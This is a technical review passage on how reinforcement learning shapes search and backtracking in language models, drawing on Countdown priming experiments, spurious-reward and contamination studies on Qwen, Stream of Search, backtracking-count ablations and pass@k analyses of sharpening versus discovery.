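The researchers primed the models with a short supervised fine-tuning on chosen traces before reinforcement learning started. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the traces. For each dataset it received 1,200 Countdown puzzles, with instructions to use only certain behaviours and avoid the others. One dataset contained backtracking alone, three paired backtracking with one other behaviour (verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining), and a fifth contained all four. The models went through 1,000 examples from a dataset five times.

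After being primed with a thousand backtracking examples, both Llama and Qwen improved substantially under reinforcement learning with the same reward as before, and Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. So Llama's earlier failure did not come from a lack of capacity or from arithmetic too weak for the puzzles.

The last two of the seven datasets were controls. One had empty reasoning traces, and the other had traces filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the examples with all four behaviours. Llama finished at about 30 to 35 per cent with either dataset, roughly the same as without priming, so longer answers and a little practice with fine-tuning examples were not enough to improve its result.

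These controls do not rule out the possibility that any sensible trace written by Claude would have helped, because placeholder tokens contain no reasoning. A stricter control would prime Llama with traces that reason directly to an answer without backtracking. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) included such a condition and found that, on Countdown, examples with one backtrack worked better than examples with none.

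All five behaviour datasets contain backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether verification would have been enough without it. It may not be possible to separate the two cleanly. A model that abandons an attempt has usually detected that the attempt missed the target, so the "backtracking only" traces probably contain some implicit checking.

### Priming with wrong solutions

Claude did not always solve the puzzles, so Gandhi and colleagues could also prime Llama with a version of the all-behaviours dataset in which every final answer was wrong. After reinforcement learning, Llama performed as well as it did after priming with correct solutions.

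This means the priming probably did not work by teaching Llama the answers to Countdown puzzles. Llama needed examples of how to try possible solutions and check them, and reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts that succeeded. The result also fits how outcome reward works, because a habit learned from failed attempts can still lead to a correct answer later.

However, the traces were called wrong only because their final answers were incorrect. They still came from a much stronger model and presumably contained many correct sums and sensible comparisons with the target. The experiment does not test priming with traces whose individual steps are wrong too. *SkillFactory* avoids the dependence on a stronger model in a different way, by rearranging the weaker model's own samples into fine-tuning examples.

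### What reinforcement learning kept

After priming had taught Llama all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. This may be because each puzzle has only three or four numbers and the model has room for dozens of attempts, so it can do well by trying combinations and checking them, and gains less from planning.

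But subgoal setting and backward chaining survived when the priming paired either of them with backtracking alone, so harm was not the reason training discarded them elsewhere. Verification may have made them redundant when it was available, or they may have survived only because they appeared in successful traces. A behaviour's persistence is therefore weaker evidence of its usefulness than an increase in its frequency.

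After priming with the empty traces, Qwen stopped exploring the four behaviours and performed worse. Evidently, a short fine-tuning run can suppress a habit that a base model already has as well as add one that it lacks. Any experiment that fine-tunes a model on a new format before reinforcement learning could therefore change the model's starting habits by accident.

### Adding the behaviours through mathematical text

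All the priming examples were Countdown puzzles, so Llama might have learned a method for Countdown and little else. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to teach the behaviours through more general text. They began with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and used Qwen2.5-32B to look for the four behaviours. Backtracking and verification were infrequent in a random sample of 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, another mathematical collection. Published mathematics usually presents the finished argument without the failed attempts.

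The researchers then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents with the behaviours and the other from documents with almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with the thoughts in the first person. The researchers trained Llama further on one set or the other before starting reinforcement learning on Countdown.

Llama performed about as well as Qwen with the behaviour-rich text, but improved only a little with the behaviour-poor text, where its traces resembled those of the original Llama. This is the strongest of the interventions because the control also contained real mathematics in the same format and quantity. Both sets also exposed Llama to Qwen's style of writing, so it is unlikely that Llama merely needed that or more mathematics. The result also shows that the examples need not come from Countdown.

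The two sets did differ in one unintended way. The instructions for rewriting the behaviour-rich documents required Qwen2.5-32B to make sure the thoughts contained the behaviours, but the instructions for the control set did not. Some of the backtracking in the behaviour-rich set may therefore have come from Qwen2.5-32B rather than the original web pages. The experiment is good evidence that training text rich in these behaviours helps, but weaker evidence that selecting the right web pages would be enough.

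Gandhi and colleagues call this stage continued pretraining, though it corresponds to mid-training as defined here. It used only 8.3 million tokens, while Olmo 3's mid-training was about 12,000 times as large. If so little data can change the outcome of reinforcement learning this much, a small share of reasoning traces in a developer's mid-training data could do the same.

### Sufficient and necessary

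Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours help cause improvement, and they describe some of them as necessary. The evidence is stronger for one of these claims than for the other.

Adding the behaviours to Llama before this training was enough for it to match Qwen, when it would otherwise have stalled at about 30 per cent. The researchers kept the later training the same and got this result with two kinds of teaching material. This is reasonable evidence that the behaviours caused the improvement, at least for Llama on Countdown.

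To show that the behaviours are necessary, someone would have to remove them from a model that has them, leave the rest of its reasoning intact and see whether it still learns. Priming Qwen with empty traces comes closest to this test, but it discourages reasoning of every kind. Llama rose from a low score to about 30 per cent with hardly any visible backtracking or verification, so some improvement is possible without the four behaviours, though they may be needed to get from 30 to 60 per cent within 250 steps.

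The length of the runs matters too. Llama showed few of the behaviours at the start, but not none. At 1,024 answers per step, a behaviour found in one answer in a thousand would appear about once a step. The updates would strengthen it only if it appeared often enough in correct answers. The Mini-R1 and Lian runs were longer, so Llama may have needed more time, or larger groups of answers, to develop the behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this.

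The same behaviours may matter less on other tasks. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* found that models learned Arc-1D, a pattern puzzle, best when first trained on examples with no backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task.

### Seeds, classifier errors and a single puzzle

The study does not report repeated runs with different random seeds. Chance in the choice of test puzzles probably doesn't explain a gap of 30 percentage points, because the standard error is only about 1.4 points if each accuracy figure comes from one validation batch of 1,312 puzzles. But that standard error doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The overall pattern is reassuring, because several separately primed models improved and the controls did not. Finer comparisons are less secure, including the finding that wrong solutions worked exactly as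 well as correct ones.

The study also does not report comparing GPT-4o-mini's counts with those of human readers. The boundaries between the behaviours are not obvious. In the example with the target 32, making 8 is a subgoal, but it comes from working backwards, so a classifier could count it as either behaviour or both.

Other studies define backtracking differently. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), on training a general-purpose reasoning model, gives its classifier stricter rules. Every step belongs to exactly one category. Noticing a failure counts as verification, and only the change of direction that follows counts as backtracking, which excludes moving on to the next calculation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* uses a prompt to count cases in which the model realizes that a path won't work and goes back to try a different one. These instructions could produce quite different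 totals for a Countdown trace that runs through a list of combinations, so counts from separate studies are not directly comparable.

Classifier errors cannot change the finding that primed Llama solved more puzzles, because a program scored the Countdown answers. They could change the account of which behaviours training strengthened, and the comparison between the untrained models. They could also have put some documents into the wrong OpenWebMath set, although random errors would tend to make the two sets more alike. The counts also cover only what a model writes. Late in training, Qwen mostly stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one after another, so a falling count of verification does not necessarily mean that it had stopped checking.

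A more serious limit is that the result relies on one puzzle and two model families. *OctoThinker* (2025) extends it to mathematics, though with the same two families. It put Llama-3.2-3B through mid-training before reinforcement learning. The version trained for long reasoning consistently did better than the original Llama and came closer to Qwen2.5-3B. This supports the view that Llama's disadvantage lies in its training data, but it does not show that backtracking or verification made the difference, because the mid-training could have improved Llama's mathematics in many ways.

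*SimpleRL-Zoo* tests a wider range of base models, ten in all, including Mistral and DeepSeek-Math as well as Llama and Qwen. It warns that Qwen2.5 may be unrepresentative because its base models can already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers. It also reports that answers could grow longer without a matching increase in verification.

### Rewards that contain no information

Other research casts doubt on what experiments with Qwen can show. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

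| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gives most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model gives most often | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Although random rewards contain no information about mathematics, they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models, which belong to other families, nearly always failed to improve or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards. The models tested included Llama-3.2-3B, the one used on Countdown.

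Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers without it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90 per cent, and accuracy rose with it.

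They then changed the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. They also withheld the format reward from answers that contained Python, and the reward no longer helped. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did better without code, although it used code in 92 per cent of its answers. The same opening sentence cut its score by 19.4 points. Most of that model's gains from training came on problems where it switched from code to ordinary language.

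As in the Countdown finding, the model starts with some habits that work better than others, and training shifts it towards those. But Qwen2.5-Math could make this shift even when the reward did not identify correct answers.

### How a random reward can change a model

In GRPO the advantages average zero, so the pushes up and down from a random reward should cancel out. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent push that random rewards can still give a model to clipping, PPO's limit on the size of each change, which GRPO also uses.

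Clipping blocks updates that would move a token's probability further outside a set band, but allows updates that bring it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a band of 20 per cent. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and corrections from the two sides roughly balance. If it starts at 0.85, the upper edge is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only corrections are upwards. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely, and so do the behaviours they are part of.

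In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards with clipping raised both code reasoning and accuracy. Without clipping, a run could get better or worse depending on the seed. Clipping only has an effect when there is more than one update per batch, which the PPO settings in the Countdown runs allowed. Clipping could therefore have caused the same drift in those runs, alongside the effect of the real reward.

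### Memorized benchmark answers

Wu and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and answered 53.6 per cent correctly, despite not having the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not reproduce the missing text exactly for any problem.

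Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps of calculation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. They conclude that spurious rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers to MATH-500.

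The evidence of contamination is strong, but the experiment with random arithmetic does not prove that contamination caused the whole effect. Besides being newer than the MATH-500 problems, the arithmetic problems require long calculations and no choice of method, so a model has less to gain from switching to a better habit. Shao and colleagues also found small gains from some spurious rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, although correct rewards clearly worked better there.

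Later replies have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports memorization, hypothesizing that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how widely a model spreads its choices, without using any information in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, adds model strength as a third possible explanation, since some non-Qwen models have also improved. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

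*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates all these accounts. It compares two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from only 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. Everything except the models' parameters was identical, so the parameters must explain the difference. In the Countdown work too, two models could write equally many checks and backtracks before training and still respond differently to the same reward, so behaviour counts may miss part of what a starting model contributes.

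### What the doubts about Qwen mean for Countdown

The memorization problem mostly does not apply to Countdown. The researchers generated their puzzles at random, so Qwen is unlikely to have stored the answers. Memorization also cannot explain why priming helped Llama, because the comparisons used versions of the same Llama model on the same kind of puzzle.

Qwen could have learned the method without having seen the puzzles, though. Gandhi and colleagues took their version of Countdown partly from *Stream of Search* (2024), an earlier project that trained models on written-out searches. If Qwen2.5's training data included similar text, or other worked examples of trial and error, Qwen would have started with an advantage that using new puzzles would not remove. Alibaba has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check. The finding that starting habits matter would still hold, but the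 Qwen run would then show a model making better use of a search method it had already learned from text, which is a much weaker result than learning to search from reward alone.

The random-arithmetic experiment is the closest available test of whether a meaningless reward could produce the same improvement on Countdown, since both tasks use newly generated sums. It suggests that the reward needs to be correct. But evaluating a given expression involves no search. In Countdown, a habit of trying many combinations is useful in itself, and a random reward could make that habit more common if Qwen already had it. A direct test would train Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with random rewards, using several seeds. If Qwen still improved a great deal, much of its lead over Llama would come from habits that almost any training could bring out; otherwise, the correct reward would matter more.

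## Teaching search by example before reinforcement learning

If a model's starting habits limit what it can learn from reward, experimenters can try to teach it the missing habits first. Priming Llama with a thousand of Claude's traces supplied these habits, although Claude determined how each search went. Other researchers generate the examples with a program, which lets them set how many mistakes each one contains. Some instead build the examples from the model's own attempts.

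### Training on written-out searches

Language models mostly learn from finished work, which rarely shows how someone recovered from a mistake. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model on searches with the dead ends left in. They trained the model, a transformer with 250 million parameters, from scratch and only on Countdown, so the experiment is closer to the toy studies than to the replications.

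A conventional program produced the searches using 12 strategies. Some were depth-first, following one path to its end before going back, and others were breadth-first, comparing several options at each stage. Rules of thumb, such as measuring the gap between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers, determined which options the program tried or dropped.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) later used the same format. The table condenses one of its traces, where the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target is 16.

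| Numbers available | Operation tried | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 11, 78, 22 | 96 − 78 = 18 | Continue with 11, 22, 18 |
| 11, 22, 18 | 22 − 11 = 11 | Continue with 18, 11 |
| 18, 11 | 18 − 11 = 7 | Not 16, so go back |
| 18, 11 | 18 + 11 = 29 | Not 16, so go back further |
| 11, 22, 18 | 18 − 11 = 7 | Continue with 22, 7 |
| 22, 7 | 22 − 7 = 15 | Not 16, so go back |
| 22, 7 | 22 + 7 = 29 | Not 16, so go back further |
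| 11, 22, 18 | 22 ÷ 11 = 2 | Continue with 18, 2 |
| 18, 2 | 18 − 2 = 16 | Target reached |

The solution is 96 − 78 − 22 ÷ 11. The full text restates the target and the available numbers at each position, so the state of the search is always written a few lines back.

For Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues trained one network on 500,000 searches generated by a program and another on the optimal solutions to the same puzzles. Only 57 per cent of the searches reached the target, so the first network was trained on far fewer correct answers. It still solved 51.3 per cent of new puzzles, compared with 25.7 per cent for the network trained on solutions. It did not simply reproduce one of the program's strategies, since its searches shared little more than half their positions with those of the most similar strategy.

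This counts as learned search under the definition used here, because no outside program controls the network. But the network learned to search by imitation. The result shows that a small transformer can carry out a written search, but not whether it would learn to do so from reward alone.

Gandhi and colleagues then used the network's own results to improve it in two ways. One method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The other, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct and short searches. The gains were modest, about 5 and 6 percentage points. The improved networks solved about 36 per cent of a sample of puzzles that the program had failed to solve when it generated the training data, but the program might have solved many of those with another of its strategies. The networks solved about 4 per cent of the puzzles that none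 of the program's 12 strategies could solve.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to turn failed searches into training examples. The method finds where a search missed the next step of a known solution, inserts that step, deletes what followed and has the model continue from there. The resulting example leads towards a solution but still resembles what the model would have written itself.

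### One long search or many short attempts

A written search is much longer than a solution, so the Stream of Search comparison gave the network trained on searches more computation per puzzle than the one trained on solutions. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches with equal computation. They trained small networks from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, either on depth-first searches or on solutions alone. At test time, the model trained on searches generated one search of up to 4,096 tokens. The model trained on solutions generated several independent answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct.

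The computation needed to generate text grows faster than the text's length, because the model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. By the study's formula, one 4,096-token search from the Countdown network takes about as much computation as eleven 512-token answers, although it is only as long as eight of them.

At equal cost, the direct model consistently did better on Countdown and the backtracking model consistently did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

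Sampling many answers and checking them is also a search, but a program outside the model runs it, and a failed answer doesn't influence the next. The program also needs a way to check answers. When Qin and colleagues instead took the direct model's most common answer to each Countdown puzzle, the model did only about as well as with a single attempt. The Countdown result therefore shows that one long written search can be a poor use of computation, but not that the direct model had learned to search.

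The backtracking model struggled partly because it copied the depth-first program too closely. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program, whereas the direct model needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies helped, but not enough to beat the direct model. A larger network did not help, since the 17-million-parameter version already performed almost as well as its training traces allowed.

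The traces were also too detailed. When the researchers left out the last step of each attempt, the model solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, up from 102 and about as many as the direct model. It had apparently learned to do the missing step without writing it down.

Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite result on Sudoku to the depth of the search. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, so starting again loses little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and starting again discards every cell already filled correctly. To test this explanation, they made Countdown deeper by chaining two puzzles. The first four of eight numbers had to make the fifth, and the last four then had to make the final target. The direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. When they made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells of each puzzle, the backtracking model's lead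 shrank too, although only the 38-million-parameter networks showed this clearly. Each accuracy figure comes from 200 puzzles, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points near 50 per cent, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

The researchers then trained both Countdown models with GRPO on puzzles the models had already seen. The backtracking model had learned an inefficient strategy by imitation, but after GRPO it solved nearly 70 per cent of the test puzzles, whereas the program it had imitated solved only 57 per cent of the training set. Its mistakes also came to resemble the program's less, which suggests that it had found a different way to search. The direct model's accuracy on a single attempt rose to just over 40 per cent, but before GRPO it could already solve those puzzles within 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, so additional attempts helped less.

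### How many backtracks the examples should contain

Those networks had no broad pretraining, but *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* reports similar experiments on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models. For Countdown and Sudoku, the researchers inserted a chosen number of detours into a known solution. Each detour enters a wrong branch and then returns to the last correct step. In one Countdown example, the trace reaches 200, subtracts 47 to get 153, then goes back to 200 and subtracts 76 to reach the target, 124.

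The models were fine-tuned on these examples and then trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy afterwards, in per cent. Arc-1D is a puzzle in which the solver infers from examples how a row of coloured cells changes.

| Task | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
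| | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

Examples with one backtrack worked best on Countdown for all three models, and again for a newer 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Solutions without backtracks were worse than no examples. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.9 per cent on Countdown through reinforcement learning alone, 9 points more than after fine-tuning on those solutions. Fine-tuning on them had evidently held the model back, as the empty traces did in the priming experiments.

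The paper concludes that harder tasks need more backtracking in the examples. The results broadly fit this, but they cover only three tasks, and the Sudoku scores are erratic. The smaller Qwen model scored zero with one backtrack, 28.9 per cent with five and zero again with ten, which looks more like failed training runs than a smooth effect of the number of backtracks. On Arc-1D, the examples also supplied knowledge of the task, because they used transformation rules written by hand. With reinforcement learning alone, the smaller Qwen model scored only 23.4 per cent on that task, so most of the improvement to 90.1 per cent came from examples with no search in them.

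Models also backtrack a different number of times than the examples they were trained on. On Countdown, average output was about 109 tokens after training on the clean solutions and 796 after training on the one-backtrack examples. A single backtrack takes only a few dozen tokens, so the model trained on one-backtrack examples had apparently learned to backtrack many times.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on wrong answers, collected from models already trained with reinforcement learning. This usually led to about the same final accuracy as fine-tuning on correct answers. For the larger Qwen model on Countdown, the two accuracies differed by 3 points. This agrees with the result of priming Llama with wrong solutions.

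By contrast, when the researchers shuffled the traces so that each one followed a different puzzle's prompt, reinforcement learning recovered almost no reward. One model trained this way still goes back a step and writes that it has found a match, but its final expression is unrelated to the calculation before it. So an example that ends in failure can still be useful, as long as its steps address the puzzle in the prompt.

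### Examples built from the model's own attempts

For most tasks, no program can write out a search to use as an example, and examples from a stronger model may teach knowledge as well as search habits. *SkillFactory* instead builds its examples from the outputs of the model being trained. The model makes 64 attempts at each question, and a checker marks them. The model then comments on each attempt and judges whether it is right, and the researchers keep only the comments whose judgment matches the checker's. They join several attempts and comments into one trace, with linking phrases such as "Let me reconsider" and a correct attempt at the end. They fine-tune the model on these traces, then train it with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers.

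The method needs no teacher, but the checker adds information by removing the comments in which the model misjudged its own work. *SkillFactory* reports that models prepared this way performed worse before reinforcement learning but generalized better to harder versions of the task after it. They also lost less of their ability on other tasks than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Accuracy before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to how good a starting point a model is.

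The model wrote each attempt in these traces without seeing the others, so no attempt uses what an earlier one found. Traces may also continue after a correct attempt, and wrong attempts are always in the minority. The examples show the model how to check an answer and start again, but it has to learn from reward when to stop and what to try next.

The method also needs at least one correct attempt at each question. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Fine-tuning a model on text very unlike its own can harm its reasoning, so they used human solutions only for grading attempts. A copy of the model compared each attempt with the human solution, which the model being trained never saw, and scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. Failed attempts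 can then earn different rewards, so a group with no correct answer can still produce useful advantages.

After this stage, the model trained on correctness alone. Xiang and colleagues report that it was a better starting point for this training than models prepared by fine-tuning, ordinary GRPO or learning from a copy of the same model that was shown the solutions. The preparation raised single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, and made verification and backtracking more common. The marking used in the preparation rewards partial progress towards a known solution, so these gains do not show what outcome reward can do by itself.

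### A search that the examples failed to teach

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) reports a case in which demonstrations, reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes all failed. Patel wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle, turned each program's steps into traces and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the traces. The model scored about 99 per cent or better on the four simplest tasks.

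The model failed on cryptarithms, in which symbols replace the digits of a few example equations. The solver has to work out which digit each symbol represents, what operation the middle symbol stands for and whether the numbers read forwards or backwards. A digit can't be determined from a single column, so Patel's program tries assignments and backtracks when they conflict. The program solved 71 per cent of the puzzles whose operation had appeared in the examples. The model solved between 1 and 7 per cent of them, however the traces were designed.

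The model failed at drawing conclusions from its arithmetic, not at the arithmetic itself. Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's traces. In the lines that rule out candidates, the arithmetic was correct 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but the conclusion followed from the numbers only 16 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the type of line. In one case the model needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded that nothing matched. In training, the phrase for rejecting a candidate had appeared only where it was right, and the model had learned to write the phrase without making the comparison that justifies it.

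The training data were part of the problem, as results on a different puzzle in the same study show. The model had to find the rule that turns one string of eight bits into another, and its accuracy was only about 5 per cent after training on Patel's hand-written traces. Patel already knew the rule when writing the traces, so they stated it without showing how to find it. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct traces worked much better, raising accuracy from 52.6 to 67.8 per cent in two rounds. The traces with inserted detours in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* have a milder form of the same defect. They always return to the right step because the researchers already know which step that is.

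Other evidence suggests that the search itself is what the model finds difficult. When Patel revealed which digit each symbol stood for, accuracy on the same cryptarithms rose from 3 to 57 per cent, while revealing half the digits barely helped. However, revealing the digits also makes the task much shorter, so this comparison cannot fully separate the difficulty of searching from the difficulty of a long derivation. Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, solved at most 4 per cent after the same fine-tuning, so the failure is not specific to Nemotron.

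Patel's conclusion that this kind of search has no faithful left-to-right trace for a model to imitate is too strong. Any search can be written from left to right if each line records what the next decision needs, and Stream of Search shows that even a small network can learn to backtrack from written examples. In Countdown, the record is a few numbers and a target, and one comparison reveals a dead end. In a cryptarithm, it has to cover up to ten digits, the possible operations and everything already tried, across several equations. When Patel's traces spelled out the backtracking step by step, the model looped and ran out of its 7,680 tokens on 64 to 72 per cent of puzzles. The model therefore seems to fail because it can't keep track of a large search within a limited text, and traces that leave out the reasons for decisions make this worse.

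The amount of training may also matter. Stream of Search trained all of its network's parameters on 500,000 searches, while Patel trained only added parameters equal to 2.7 per cent of the model. It is easier to explain why reinforcement learning failed. On the cryptarithms that required arithmetic, the average reward was at most 0.004, so a group of eight answers would contain a correct one only about 3 per cent of the time.

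The puzzles came from a competition, and the winning entry avoided the problem by doing most of the search before training instead of in the traces. Its model memorized a catalogue of 4,205 entries listing candidates for the cryptarithms, then used the trace to recall and check them. It scored 92 per cent across the nine tasks, against about 85 per cent for Patel's best model. Its traces would still contain candidates and checks like those of a model that searches.

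## Whether reinforcement learning adds search ability or strengthens what was there

A model has to solve a few Countdown puzzles on its own before it can learn anything from the reward, so training may only make the base model's rare correct answers common, which researchers call sharpening. Or it may give the model a way of solving puzzles that the base model did not have, which some call discovery. Researchers usually test this by letting the base model attempt each problem many times and checking whether it then solves as many as the trained model.

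### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If evaluators draw exactly k answers, each problem counts as 0 or 1 and the result is noisy. They therefore draw a larger number, n, count the correct answers, c, and calculate how often a random choice of k answers from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

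C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. The evaluators then average the results over all problems. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws.

Suppose a model answers a puzzle ten times and gets it right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 0.49. This shortcut underestimates pass@3 on average. When k is 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the total.

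### Reading a pass@k curve

Suppose a test has two puzzles. The base model solves the first in 10 per cent of its attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 0.06 to 0.45, but the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 14, and by k = 256 it scores almost 1 while the trained model still scores 0.5. Researchers read a curve like this as sharpening, because the base model can solve everything the trained model solves if it has enough attempts.

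That reading can be wrong for several reasons. One is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time.

The number of attempts is also finite, and a model that fails a problem 1,024 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. Training samples far more answers than that in total. The Countdown runs of Gandhi and colleagues sampled about 256,000, so a kind of success that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have appeared about 26 times, giving the reward something to strengthen. But even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Whether a base model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

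A model may also have a skill that it almost never uses, or uses on the wrong problems. Pass@k gives full credit if one of the k attempts uses the skill successfully, even if the model cannot identify which problems need it.

Comparisons at large k are also hard to interpret for search because an outside checker tests the answers, as it did for the direct model of Qin and colleagues. A base model that makes one guess per answer could match a trained model that writes out ten guesses, checks them and reports the one that works, even though only the trained model would be searching.

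### Base models that catch up

The case that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities the model already has rests largely on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the versions of these models that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO. The mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024. For programming and images, the starting models had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation.

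The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

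Yue and colleagues checked how many of these successes were lucky by reading the reasoning for problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, and it had written at least one valid reasoning trace for 24 of them. On AIME, it had done so for five out of six, excluding one unclear case.

Validity is hard to judge, however. In one of the base model's published traces, for example, the task is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, rejects this as impossible and starts again, and its third approach gives the correct answer, 73. But in the last calculation it writes the sum of the items as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, and the paper presents the trace as correct.

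Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives each successive token a high probability. The answers had low perplexity, so they resembled what the base model tends to write. This test used only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens. A single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4 per cent.

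They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and followed its scores, which the table gives in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

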